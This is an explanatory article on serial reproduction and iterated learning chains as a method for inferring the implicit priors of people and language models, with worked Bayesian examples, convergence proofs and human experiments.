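# Serial reproduction chains as a method for eliciting language models' implicit priors

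## What a serial reproduction chain is and what it is meant to reveal

Serial reproduction is a procedure in which each participant reproduces what the previous participant produced, as in the game of telephone. Psychologists have long used it to study memory and the spread of stories. More recently, researchers have replaced the participants with language models, hoping to learn what a model expects before it sees the facts of a particular case.

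Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran one of the simplest chains of this kind with GPT-4. They gave the model a man's current age and asked what age he might reach. Suppose the man is 62 and the model answers 81. A program then picks an age at random between 1 and 81, say 23, and the next prompt is about a 23-year-old. If the model answers 78, the program picks the next age between 1 and 78, and the chain continues this way for a dozen steps.

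Knowing that a man is 23 gives little idea of when he will die, so the 78 must come mostly from elsewhere, presumably from what the model learned in training about how long men live. Since each step passes on only one randomly drawn age, the man of 62 who started the chain soon stops affecting the answers. Under specific conditions, the later answers then reflect only the model's own expectation about men's lifespans. Statisticians call such an expectation a prior, and the chain is meant to reveal it through those later answers.

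### Bartlett's stories and Kirby's languages

Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist at Cambridge, reported his serial reproduction experiments in the 1932 book *Remembering*. *Iterated Learning* (Smith, 2025) describes the procedure. One participant studied a story or an image and tried to reproduce it from memory, and the next participant then studied that reproduction. The ordered series of participants is called a transmission chain, and the term also applies to a series of calls to a language model.

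The material changed a great deal as people passed it on. One drawing of an owl-like Egyptian hieroglyph became a small cat after ten reproductions. Bartlett's best-known story, "The War of the Ghosts", is a folk tale in which a young man joins a war party, realises that his companions are ghosts, and dies the next morning. Bartlett chose it because it came from a culture remote from his participants' own and was therefore likely to change a lot. It did, but so did a newspaper report of a cricket match, even though nearly all the participants who passed it on were keen on sport and knew the game's vocabulary. In general, the stories lost what made them distinctive, and arguments shrank to conventional opinions.

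Bartlett's interest was partly social. Introducing the method in *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), a chapter in the book's modern edition, he wrote that a rumour, story or design gets its final form within a group from many successive reactions, and that this form differs enough between groups to distinguish them. This anticipates the later use of the method, because if the final form depends on the group, it is evidence about the group. The evidence was weak, however, because nobody had measured beforehand what Bartlett's participants expected of a ghost story, so there was no way to check whether the story had moved toward their expectations or had merely degraded.

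Simon Kirby, a linguist at Edinburgh, came to nearly the same procedure while studying how languages get their structure. In *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2001), he simulated a language being passed from learner to learner. The simulation included no biological evolution, and the learners gained nothing by communicating well. The language still went from unstructured to fully compositional, so that the meaning of an expression followed from the meanings of its parts. This is iterated learning, a chain in which each learner infers something from the previous learner's output and produces new data for the next.

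*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017), a later survey, explains why structure appears. Each learner hears only a sample of the language. If every meaning has its own unrelated signal, any signal a learner doesn't hear is lost. Rules let a learner rebuild the missing parts, much as a reader can understand "cyan pentagon" without having seen the phrase before, so languages that can be rebuilt from a sample tend to last.

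A sceptic could reply that the simulated learners had a bias towards structure built in. Kirby concedes that in many of the early models it was far from clear what the programmers had built in. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, addressed this by making the learners follow Bayes' rule, which requires each learner's initial assumptions to be stated as a set of probabilities. They proved that if the learners choose their answers in a particular random way, the chain ends up reflecting only those probabilities.

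Kirby's simulations started with a learner and tested what language would emerge. The theorem lets an experimenter do the reverse and infer what the learner is like from what emerges. Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, applied the same kind of analysis to Bartlett's procedure, which connected the two lines of work. In Smith's account, evolutionary linguists had rediscovered Bartlett's chains some seventy years after him.

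### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule says how a learner should combine what it expected with what it has just seen. Write *h* for a hypothesis, such as "this man will die at 90", and *d* for the data, such as "he is now 45". Then

p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d).

The prior, p(h), is the probability the learner gives to the hypothesis h before seeing the data d. The likelihood, p(d | h), is the probability of those data if the hypothesis were true. The posterior, p(h | d), is the probability the learner gives to the hypothesis after seeing the data. The remaining term, p(d), only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

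In a simplified version of the opening chain, the man dies at either 60 or 90. A learner who thinks long lives are more common gives 90 a prior of 3/4. The learner is then told that the man is 45. If the experimenter draws ages uniformly from 1 to the age at death, the probability of drawing 45 is 1/60 for a man who dies at 60 and 1/90 for a man who dies at 90.

| Age at death | Prior | Likelihood of "he is 45" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
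|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1/4 | 1/60 | 1/240 | 1/3 |
| 90 | 3/4 | 1/90 | 1/120 | 2/3 |

The probability of death at 60 has risen somewhat because any one year makes up a larger share of a short life than of a long one. Had the man been 70, death at 60 would have had a likelihood of zero, and the posterior probability of death at 90 would be 1. A learner with the opposite prior, 3/4 on death at 60, would hear the same "45" and assign death at 60 a probability of 9/11. The two learners have the same data and use the same rule, so any difference between their answers comes from their priors.

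The learner still has to turn a posterior into an answer. In posterior sampling, it picks an answer at random according to the posterior probabilities, so the learner in the table says "60" one time in three. In maximizing, it always gives the most probable answer, which here is "90". Someone who saw only the maximizer's answers would think it was certain of 90, even though it assigns a one-in-three probability to the man dying at 60. The result of Griffiths and Kalish holds for learners that sample. For learners that maximize, where the chain ends up also depends on the amount and accuracy of the data passed between them.

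### What a prior can mean for a language model

Zhu and Griffiths inferred GPT-4's expectations about lifespans from its responses rather than reading them from a table stored in the model. A language model uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a prompt into a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. A program then draws one of these words or pieces at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at a temperature of 1 the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Zhu and Griffiths chose a temperature of 1 because it fits the idea of posterior sampling.

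Each age in the prompt thus yields a distribution of answers. The model's implicit prior is the prior that a Bayesian learner would need in order to produce the same distributions. It is inferred from the model's behaviour and may not exist. For example, if a model always answered 95 for a man of 40 and always answered 70 for a man of 41, no prior would fit, because being 41 does not rule out living to 95.

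The model's weights stay fixed for the whole chain and only the prompt changes, so any learning is in-context learning, in which the model uses information in its prompt. Zhu and Griffiths distinguish this from experiments in which researchers retrain a model on the output of other models, which can make it forget rare events. They also state the method's underlying assumption, that a model answering from a prompt behaves roughly like a Bayesian learner sampling from its posterior.

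A language model suits the theory better than people do in one respect. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) assumes in its convergence argument that all participants share the same posterior for the same data. Real people have different expectations, and Smith lists how chains behave in such mixed groups as an open question. A chain that repeatedly calls one model with one prompt template meets the assumption automatically.

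A chain measures a model together with a prompt, so a claim about "GPT-4's prior" is incomplete without the prompt. Before the question about the man's age, GPT-4 received the instruction "You are an expert at predicting future events." The question concerned "a random man", with no country or century given. A prompt about a man in medieval France would presumably lead the same model's chain to different answers. In a different task, about how strongly one thing causes another, Zhu and Griffiths kept the starting values and the sampling rule but changed the cover story. One version described machines that detect a new kind of pencil lead, and another described psychics trying to make molecules emit photons. Apart from chance, only the wording of the prompt could make those two chains end in different places.

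### Why run a chain instead of asking

The obvious alternative is to ask the model what it expects, but it doesn't always give a definite answer. When Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 directly when superhuman AI, zero carbon emissions or a Mars colony would arrive, most replies opened with an apology for being unable to give a precise prediction. The useful replies tended to offer ranges as wide as 2040 to 2100. Inside a chain, the same model produced definite years. Some of this improvement may be due to the prompts rather than the chaining, because the chain's prompts asked for a single year with no other text and supplied a premise, such as AI reaching human-level intelligence by a given date. Newer models may also answer direct questions more readily than GPT-4 did in 2024.

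A model may also give a trained answer when asked directly. Developers adjust how their models reply on sensitive subjects, so a model's careful answer to whether women make good engineers may only repeat what it was trained to say. The same model might behave differently when the subject comes up in passing, in a story or an estimate. This is a reason to try an indirect method such as a serial reproduction chain, but the chain runs on the same adjusted weights, so its results may still reflect that training.

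A model may also answer willingly but describe its own expectations incorrectly. Describing expectations is a different task from using them, and a system that has learned to produce text could do the two quite differently. *AutoElicit* (2024), which uses language models as a source of expert priors for statistical models, tests whether the prior a model states is also the one it uses when making predictions from a prompt, and estimates the latter from the predictions themselves.

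The last reason is statistical, and it would apply even if a model reported its beliefs accurately. A prior can have too small an effect on any one answer to notice. Suppose a coin has landed heads 7 times in 10, and the question is how many heads to expect in the next 100 flips. A learner who thinks every degree of bias equally likely should expect 66.7 on average. A learner who gives more weight to coins that nearly always land the same way (a standard U-shaped prior, the beta distribution with both parameters at one half) should expect 68.2, a difference of only 1.5 heads. But if both learners sample from their posteriors in a long chain, the first will put about 20% of its estimates of the coin's chance of heads below one tenth or above nine tenths, and the second about 41%. Zhu and Griffiths say that psychologists turned to chains to study how people estimate proportions because priors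 have such a weak effect on single judgments.

### Estimation chains and retelling chains

In an estimation chain, such as the lifespan chain or the coin chain, the model estimates a quantity, and the experimenter uses that estimate to draw the next data from a known likelihood. Bartlett's experiments had no such step. After the model answers 81, for example, a program draws an age below 81 by a rule that the experimenter chose and can write down. The model sees only that age, never its own answer. Every term in Bayes' rule then has a counterpart in the procedure except the prior, which is the unknown.

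A retelling chain is closer to the game of telephone, since the model rewrites or relays a text and its output becomes the next input. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, describes the usual version with people, in which participants pass a short story from one to the next and the researcher tracks how it changes. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* compares people with a language model on such a task, and *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* reports on a loop that alternates between words and pictures. Retelling suits non-numerical material. For example, *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes a chain in which people passed on a story with some details that fitted gender stereotypes and others that went against them.

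The theory applies less directly to these chains. A retold story is not obviously an estimate of anything, and no program uses one retelling to generate data for the next by a known rule. Xu and Griffiths analyzed serial reproduction formally, but for people who reconstruct a stimulus from memory and can fill the gaps with their expectations. A language model asked to rewrite a story has the whole text in its prompt and could copy it word for word. When the text drifts anyway, the cause may be the instruction to rewrite or a habit of style as easily as an expectation about how such stories go. Many chains with different starting points may still converge on the same kind of text, which is called an attractor. But if every story becomes a short, cheerful paragraph, the model may expect events to turn out well, or it may simply write that way.

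## Why a chain of Bayesian learners ends at their prior

The lifespan chain can reveal GPT-4's prior only if its samples eventually stop depending on the starting age, and a proof by Griffiths and Kalish shows when that happens. In their version of iterated learning, each learner samples a hypothesis from its posterior and uses it to generate the data for the next learner.

Each hypothesis depends on the one before it and on nothing earlier, so the sequence is a Markov chain. A Markov chain can have a stationary distribution, which is a probability distribution that stays the same when the chain takes another step. If the learners sample from their posteriors, the stationary distribution over hypotheses is their prior.

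### The proof and its conditions

Suppose that at some step the probability of each hypothesis h is exactly its prior, p(h). The learner at that step generates data d with probability

p(d) = Σₕ p(d | h) × p(h),

where Σₕ means adding up over all the hypotheses. This is the same p(d) that appears in Bayes' rule. The next learner sees d and picks a hypothesis h′ with probability p(d | h′) × p(h′) / p(d). To get the overall probability of h′, multiply this by the probability of each possible d and add up:

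Σ_d [p(d | h′) × p(h′) / p(d)] × p(d) = p(h′) × Σ_d p(d | h′) = p(h′).

The two copies of p(d) cancel, and the last sum equals one because it adds the probabilities of all possible data. A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there.

With a finite number of hypotheses, a standard theorem guarantees that the chain approaches its stationary distribution from any start, provided that it can move from every hypothesis to every other in some number of steps and isn't locked into a regular cycle. The first condition fails, for example, if two languages share no utterances and speakers never make mistakes. A learner who hears one language can then never infer the other, so the chain keeps its initial language forever. When both conditions hold, the starting data enter the chain once and affect the next few learners, while every learner applies the prior.

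The probability that a chain is at a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, but the chain itself keeps moving between hypotheses. If the prior gives some hypothesis 70%, a long chain spends about 70% of its steps there, and about 70 out of 100 chains should be there at any late step. Neighbouring steps in one chain tend to be similar, so a thousand steps carry less information about the prior than a thousand independent draws from it.

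Iterated learning is a form of Gibbs sampling, a method statisticians already used when two quantities have a joint distribution that is hard to sample from directly. A Gibbs sampler draws the first quantity given the current value of the second, then the second given the new value of the first, and repeats. In the long run the pairs follow the joint distribution. Iterated learning draws a hypothesis given the data and then data given the hypothesis, so it is a Gibbs sampler for p(d | h) × p(h). Existing results about Gibbs samplers therefore apply to it, including one that the distance to the target distribution shrinks geometrically with the number of steps.

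The proof assumes that the learners all have the same prior and all answer by sampling, and that the likelihood they use in Bayes' rule matches the process that generates the data. It also assumes that each learner gets its data only from the previous one, so the proof doesn't cover prompts that also contain all the earlier answers.

The result does not depend on how much data each learner sees. This is surprising given Kirby's explanation of linguistic structure, in which languages become compositional because each learner hears only a sample. Griffiths and Kalish tested this with simulated learners choosing among 260 small languages, four of them compositional. The compositional languages appeared often when the prior gave them a total probability of 50%, and rarely when it gave them 1%. Raising the number of utterances per generation from one to ten made the chains change language less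 often but did not affect the final frequencies. When learners sample a language from their posterior, limited data cannot create structure that the prior doesn't already favour.

In the same paper, the prior covers everything that affects how easily a learner adopts a hypothesis, including experience from other domains, so it need not be innate or a conscious belief. For a language model, it would cover training and whatever stays fixed in the prompt. The paper's result for data also holds for a learner that averages the predictions of all hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, instead of committing to one. Such a learner is closer to a system that simply predicts text.

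### Two languages, sampled and maximized

A small example shows how much depends on sampling. Suppose there are two languages, A and B, each with one typical utterance. Each learner hears a single utterance from the previous learner. Speakers produce their own language's typical utterance 90% of the time and the other language's 10% of the time. Every learner starts with a prior of 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B.

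A learner who hears A's utterance gives A a posterior of 0.63/0.66, or about 0.955. A learner who hears B's utterance gives A a posterior of 0.07/0.34, or about 0.206. If the previous learner spoke B, the new one hears A's utterance with probability 0.1 and B's with probability 0.9, so a sampling learner switches to A with probability

0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.206 ≈ 0.281.

The same calculation for a learner whose predecessor spoke A gives a probability of about 0.120 of switching to B. The chain is in balance when switches in both directions are equally common. This happens when A has a share of 0.7, because 0.7 × 0.120 and 0.3 × 0.281 are both about 0.084. That share equals the learners' prior probability of A, although no learner reported that prior.

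A maximizing learner adopts whichever language has the higher posterior. When speakers are 90% reliable, that is always the language that matches the utterance it heard, so the chain changes language only when a speaker makes a mistake. Mistakes are equally common in both languages, so each language ends up being used half the time.

If the utterances are only 60% reliable, a learner who hears B's utterance still gives A a posterior of 0.28/0.46, or about 0.61, so a maximizer picks A whatever it hears. Every learner in a chain of maximizers therefore speaks A. Samplers still settle at speaking A with probability 0.7.

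| Reliability | Learner | Chance of switching from B to A | Chance of switching from A to B | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Sampling | 0.281 | 0.120 | 0.7 |
| 90% | Maximizing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 60% | Sampling | 0.676 | 0.290 | 0.7 |
| 60% | Maximizing | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An experimenter who observed only maximizers could not recover the prior, because at 90% reliability every prior on A between 0.5 and 0.9 leads to the same even split. But a chain of maximizers can sometimes show which language the prior favors. If half of all situations call for the same utterance in both languages, the utterance is uninformative half the time, and maximizers then choose A. By the formula of Griffiths and Kalish, the probability of A in their chain settles at about 0.92 for the same range of priors.

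Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, give another example, with three hypotheses and a prior of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. When each maximizer passed on one observation, the three hypotheses ended up equally common. When each passed on two, with nothing else changed, the shares became about 83%, 15% and 3%. Neither result matches the prior.

Maximizing often exaggerates what the prior favours. In the simulation with 260 languages, maximizers with a prior of one half on the compositional languages, passing on one utterance at a time, spoke only those languages. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, likewise showed that cultural transmission can accentuate a very small bias towards regularity. So if a chain of language models ends with nearly every answer the same, the models may have a strong prior, or they may have a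 weak prior and tend to give the most probable answer. Setting the temperature to 1 doesn't rule out the second explanation, because the model's probabilities may be more concentrated than a posterior would be.

### How fast a chain forgets its start

The theorem describes the long run, but experiments stop after a limited number of steps. In the two-language example with 90% reliability, about 60% of the start's remaining influence (1 − 0.281 − 0.120) survives each sampling learner. A chain that begins with a speaker of B has a 28% chance of being in A after one step, 45% after two and 65% after five. At 60% reliability, only about 3% of the start's influence survives a single step. Noisy data speed up convergence because they give each learner less evidence of the previous learner's language.

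For proportions, such as a coin's chance of landing heads, the speed of convergence to the prior has a simple formula. Suppose a learner sees x heads in n flips and samples an estimate of the coin's chance of heads. A program then flips a simulated coin with that chance n times and passes the results to the next learner. In *The evolution of frequency distributions*, Reali and Griffiths (2009) studied iterated learning of frequencies to relate learners' expectations to regularization, in which variable forms in a language become more consistent.

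The usual prior for a proportion is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Its two numbers act like a heads and b tails that the learner has already seen, so its mean is a/(a+b). After x heads in n real flips, the posterior is Beta(a+x, b+n−x), with mean (a+x)/(a+b+n). Rearranging gives

expected estimate = w × (x/n) + (1 − w) × a/(a+b), where w = n/(n+a+b).

The learner's expected estimate is a weighted average of the observed proportion, with weight w, and the prior mean, with weight 1 − w. The next set of flips, on average, matches the learner's estimate. Each step therefore multiplies the expected estimate's distance from the prior mean by w, and after t steps a fraction wᵗ of the original distance is left.

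The following chains all pass on ten flips at a time and run for twelve steps, the same length as the lifespan chain. The last column assumes that the first learner saw nine heads in ten flips.

| Prior | Prior mean | w | Starting influence left after 12 steps | Average estimate after 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.80 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.833 | 11% | 0.54 |
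| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.980 | 79% | 0.82 |

The learner with the Beta(8, 2) prior expects most coins to land heads around 80% of the time. The learner with the Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior has no preference for heads over tails but expects nearly every coin to land the same way each time. Yet after twelve steps their average estimates are 0.80 and 0.82, so an experimenter who looked only at averages would think their expectations were similar. A second set of chains starting from one head in ten would reveal the difference. The first learner would again average 0.80, and the second would average about 0.18. The starting point's influence would take 152 steps to fall below 5% in the Beta(0.1, 0.1) chain, compared with 17 steps for Beta(1, 1) and 5 for Beta(8, 2).

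This makes it hard to choose the number of steps in advance, because it depends on the prior that the chain is meant to discover. Starting chains from opposite extremes and running them until they agree is a reasonable safeguard. Passing on less data at each step also speeds convergence. With the flat Beta(1, 1) prior and 100 flips per step, w is 100/102, so the chain converges exactly as slowly as one with a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior and ten flips. Diaconis, Khare and Saloff-Coste (2008), in *Gibbs Sampling, Exponential Families and Orthogonal Polynomials*, simulated this 100-flip chain and derived sharp convergence rates for it and several related Gibbs samplers.

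The influence of a chain's starting point may persist indefinitely if the amount of data keeps growing. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that a slight, steady increase in the length of the learning sessions is enough to sustain any language from a discrete class. The transition probabilities then change with each generation, so the theorem about stationary distributions does not apply.

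### Reproducing something from memory

The experimenter in the coin chain records the learner's estimate, which is the hypothesis itself, but in Bartlett's procedure the experimenter records only what each participant reproduces. This changes where the observed chain ends, as Xu and Griffiths show in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* for stimuli that vary along one dimension, such as fish of different widths.

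They assume that participants expect widths to follow a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². A participant sees a width x, which they treat as a noisy reading of the true width, with noise variance σₓ². Bayes' rule then gives a normal posterior with mean λx + (1 − λ)μ₀ and variance λσₓ², where

λ = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₓ²).

The participant stores a sample from this posterior and, when reproducing it, adds fresh noise of variance σₓ². The next width, x′, is therefore

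x′ = λx + (1 − λ)μ₀ + noise, with noise variance (1 + λ)σₓ².

Each step moves the expected reproduction closer to μ₀, multiplying its distance by λ. The variance settles at the value V that another step leaves unchanged, so V = λ²V + (1 + λ)σₓ². Solving this gives V = σₓ²/(1 − λ), which equals σ₀² + σₓ². The reproductions therefore settle around the prior mean, but with the prior variance plus the noise variance.

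Suppose people expect fish to be 30 mm wide with a standard deviation of 4 mm, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 mm. The final reproductions will have a standard deviation of 5 mm, because the variances add (16 + 9 = 25). An experimenter who treated them as the prior would overestimate how much people expect widths to vary. Since λ is 0.64, chains that started with a 50 mm fish would average about 43 mm after one reproduction, 32 mm after five and 30 mm after ten.

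Xu and Griffiths also consider participants who store their best estimate instead of a sample, or who reproduce the stored width without error. With the same numbers, chains under the four combinations end as follows.

| What the participant stores | How the participant reproduces it | Final standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A sample from the posterior | With noise | 5.0 mm |
| A sample from the posterior | Exactly | 3.1 mm |
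| The best estimate | With noise | 3.9 mm |
| The best estimate | Exactly | 0 mm |

All four chains centre on 30 mm and approach it at the same rate, so the average is much more reliable evidence about the prior than the spread. The last combination was set aside for people, whose responses always vary, but it is more plausible for a language model at temperature zero, which gives nearly the same answer every time.

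The extra variance in the first row is an instance of a general rule. Under the conditions of the theorem, the hypotheses settle at the prior, and the data settle at the prior predictive distribution, which is the distribution you get by drawing a hypothesis from the prior and then generating data from it. In the lifespan chain, GPT-4's answers are the hypotheses, so they should settle at its prior for age at death. The current ages in the prompts are the data, and they would average about half as much as the answers.

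### Several teachers and wrong assumptions about the data

The original analysis extends from a single line of learners to a very large population, as long as each learner learns from one randomly chosen member. In *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009), learners can hear utterances from several speakers, but each still chooses a single language by sampling from its posterior.

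In one of his simulations, the prior on the favoured language was 0.6, speakers made mistakes 5% of the time and each learner heard three utterances. With one teacher per learner, the favoured language settled at 60% of the population. With a randomly chosen speaker for each utterance, one language took over almost completely. It was the favoured language if more than about 45% of the population spoke it at the start, and the other language if not. When the population started evenly split, 97.8% ended up speaking the favoured language with a prior of 0.51 and 99.3% with a prior of 0.9, so the strength of the preference could hardly be inferred from the outcome.

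This happens because Smith's learners wrongly assume that one language generated everything they heard. After two utterances typical of A and one typical of B, they treat A as 19 times (0.95/0.05) better supported than B, although a community divided two to one could easily have produced that mixture. The majority language therefore gains speakers in each generation. Smith notes that the original result might hold again if learners understood that their data could come from speakers of different languages.

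Ferdinand and Zuidema found the same failure with only two sampling learners per generation, whose output was pooled and passed to the next generation. The pooled data came from a mixture that none of the learners' hypotheses described. They conclude that a chain reaches the prior only if learners know the possible sources of their data perfectly, carry out the Bayesian calculation perfectly and then sample. They expect this to be the exception among people. In their own results, however, the chain still matched the prior when the hypotheses made fairly similar predictions and the prior was only weakly biased, so the size of the learners' error also matters.

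In the two-language example, an error of this kind changes the result even with one teacher. Suppose learners believe that utterances are 90% reliable, but speakers never make mistakes. A sampling learner then switches from B to A with probability 0.206 and from A to B with probability 0.045, so the chain settles at a probability of about 0.82 for A instead of 0.7. If the true reliability is 60%, it settles at about 0.59. In both cases the learners' prior for A is 0.7 and they apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they use the wrong likelihood.

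Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, in *When extremists win*, describe a jury whose members mistake each other's votes for independent evidence. Each juror privately gives the plaintiff a 60% chance of being in the right, then sees the previous juror's vote. They treat that vote as independent evidence that is 90% reliable, although the previous juror heard only the same trial. A chain of such jurors ends up voting for the plaintiff 67% of the time. The jurors also tend to vote as a bloc, because each trusts their own judgment too little and their neighbour's too much.

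An estimation chain with a language model is open to the same error. The program in the lifespan chain draws ages uniformly, but GPT-4 doesn't have this information. If it assumes that people usually ask such questions about older men, its posterior will differ from the one in the proof, and the chain may end somewhere other than GPT-4's prior.

### Learners with different priors

A chain of learners with different priors does not necessarily end at the average of those priors, as simulations by Navarro and colleagues show. Half of their learners had a Beta(2, 1) prior and so initially expected 67% of sentences to follow a grammatical rule. The other half had a Beta(1, 10) prior and expected 9%. Each learner saw ten sentences and produced ten more. The mixed chain settled at 27%, below the 38% average of the two expectations.

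The formula for the speed of convergence explains the gap. With ten sentences, the Beta(2, 1) learner gives a weight of 10/13, or 0.77, to what it has just seen, and the Beta(1, 10) learner gives it 10/21, or 0.48, so the Beta(2, 1) learner adapts more to the other. The average that this mixture leaves unchanged is 27%, as in the simulation. In the mixed chain, the Beta(2, 1) learners followed the rule 36% of the time, down from their prior mean of 67%, while the Beta(1, 10) learners followed it 17.5% of the time, up from 9%.

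A small minority of learners can have a large effect. In another simulation, 95% of the learners had a flat prior and 5% had a Beta(100, 1) prior, which strongly favours the rule. The population ended up following the rule almost 80% of the time. When the learners maximized instead of sampling, nearly everyone followed it. But mixing learners with different priors does not always distort the result. Ferdinand and Zuidema found that when sampling learners with different priors worked side by side in each generation and pooled their data, the chain ended at the average of what each type would have produced alone.

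If a chain alternates between models, or between prompts that give the model different personas, its result might not match the prior of any of them. It would lean towards whichever model or persona responds least to the data. A chain with one model and one prompt avoids this problem.

### When the world adds information

So far, each learner has learned only from the previous learner. In *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, Perfors and Navarro (2011) consider learners who also see the events x that the utterances describe. The original proof assumes that events alone reveal nothing about which language h is in use, so p(h | x) = p(h). Perfors and Navarro drop this assumption. For example, a learner who sees objects that fall into two clear size groups may find a language with separate words for large and small things more plausible, even before hearing any words.

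New events arrive in every generation, and they come from the world instead of from the previous learner. If Q(x) is the probability that the world produces the events x, the chain settles approximately at

Σₓ p(h | x) × Q(x).

This is the posterior that learners would have after seeing the world's events but no language, averaged over the events they might see. With no events, it reduces to the prior. The derivation assumes that each learner's events are representative, so that the posterior from the actual sample is close to this average. The authors call this a relatively weak requirement, which is true for large samples. With only a few events per learner, p(h | x) can vary a lot between samples, making the formula less accurate.

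The same thing can happen in a chain of prompts. If every prompt in the lifespan chain included a few real obituaries, the answers would settle near GPT-4's prior as updated by obituaries. That may be worth measuring, but it would be a mistake to report it as the model's prior without them.

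## Experiments with people

The convergence proof assumes ideal learners, so experiments are needed to test whether chains of real people also converge to a prior. The most direct test is to teach people a prior and see whether the chain reproduces it. More often, researchers have had only a rough idea of what the prior should be, for example because they knew which patterns people find easy to learn. In some cases nobody knew the prior beforehand, so the experiment could show only that the chains converged to a plausible result.

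### Fish of a known width

In *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, students at Berkeley reproduced the widths of fish from memory. They first learned to tell farmed fish from ocean fish. The ocean fish came in all widths from 2.63 to 5.75 cm, while the farmed fish clustered around 3.66 cm for one group of students and 4.72 cm for the other. Each student then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted another fish until its width seemed to match.

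In one version, the first student in each group reproduced 120 fish widths spread evenly over the whole range, the next student reproduced the first student's answers, and so on through 18 students. In another version, 40 students each produced three 40-step chains alone, starting from a narrow, a medium and a wide fish. The experimenters mixed in other fish so that the students wouldn't notice they were reproducing their own earlier answers.

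| Average width (cm) | Narrow-fish group | Wide-fish group |
|---|---|---|
| In training | 3.66 | 4.72 |
| At the end of chains between students | 3.20 | 3.68 |
| In the second half of chains by single students | 3.32 | 4.01 |

Different training led to different endpoints, as the theory predicts. The single-student chains are better evidence than the other version, in which all 120 chains pass through the same 18 people, so one careless student affects every chain. However, the analysis of the single-student chains left out students whose three chains never crossed, which weakens that evidence.

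Neither version returned the trained averages. The wide-fish chains started at an average of about 4.2 cm and moved away from the trained 4.72 cm, so running them longer would probably not have helped. Xu and Griffiths suspected that students already expected fish to be narrower than the ones in training. They ran the single-student version again without any training, and the 28 students' chains settled at an average of 3.54 cm. A compromise between this expectation and the training would explain the wide-fish results but not the narrow-fish results, because the narrow-fish chains ended below both 3.54 cm and the trained 3.66 cm.

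A small, constant error in reproduction could explain why the chains ended 0.34 cm below the trained average. If every reproduction is too narrow by an amount b, the chain settles b/(1 − λ) below the prior mean, where λ is the fraction of a deviation that remains after each step. When students in the narrow-fish group reproduced fish drawn from the training distribution, their answers averaged 3.63 cm, about 0.03 cm too narrow. The correlation between successive widths in their chains was 0.90, which estimates λ once a chain has settled. With that value, an error of 0.03 cm would shift the endpoint by 0.3 cm, close to the observed gap.

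But the same numbers fit students who made no such error and expected fish of about 3.36 cm. The chain magnifies a habit of stopping the adjustment too early as much as it magnifies an expectation, so its endpoint doesn't show which one caused it.

Xu and Griffiths also tested whether chains recover the shape of a prior. Seventy students learned that red fish averaged 3.66 cm wide and blue fish 4.72 cm, so the combined distribution of widths had two peaks. When the fish in the chains were coloured, the final widths of 34 out of 35 students fitted two clusters better than one. When the fish were grey, so that students had to rely on the combined distribution, this was true of 18 out of 34. Some chains therefore recovered a two-peaked prior, but a single grey-fish chain would have had little better than an even chance of showing it.

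### Straight lines and simple categories

Researchers cannot set people's priors outside the laboratory, but decades of research on learning show which patterns people pick up quickly. In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) describe an earlier experiment of theirs that relied on these findings. Students saw a horizontal bar and set the height of a vertical one, learning how the two were related from feedback on 50 examples. Each student then answered 50 more items without feedback, and these answers became the next student's examples. The experiment had 288 students in 32 chains of nine.

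Eight chains started from a rising straight line, eight from a falling line, eight from a U-shaped curve and eight from random pairs of lengths. Earlier work had shown that people guess rising lines first and learn them fastest. All eight chains that began with a rising line kept it, and 20 of the other 24 ended with one. Three ended with a falling line, and one had not settled after nine students.

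This is good evidence that chains move toward what people find natural, even when they start from random data. It is weaker evidence that the stationary distribution exactly equals the prior, because the earlier research gave only an order of preference, not probabilities. Learners who always chose the most probable line would also have ended up with rising lines, perhaps even more often.

Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006) made a finer comparison in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*. Their participants saw drawings of amoebae whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small, giving eight possible amoebae. A species consisted of four of these, and psychologists sort the 70 possible species into six types. A Type I species is defined by one feature, such as "black nucleus", and a Type II species by two. Types III, IV and V are defined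 by one feature with an exception. In Type VI, no two members share more than one feature. Earlier studies had found Type I the easiest to learn, then Type II, then the three types with exceptions, and Type VI the hardest.

On each trial, a participant saw two members of a species and chose among the 15 species that contained both. A program then drew two members of the chosen species for the next trial in that chain. Each participant completed six chains of ten steps, one starting from each type. The prior that best fitted their choices was as follows.

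| Type | Number of species | Share of the prior | Share per species |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 6 | 68.7% | 11.5% |
| II | 6 | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| III | 24 | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| IV | 8 | 1.2% | 0.15% |
| V | 24 | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| VI | 2 | 3.9% | 2.0% |

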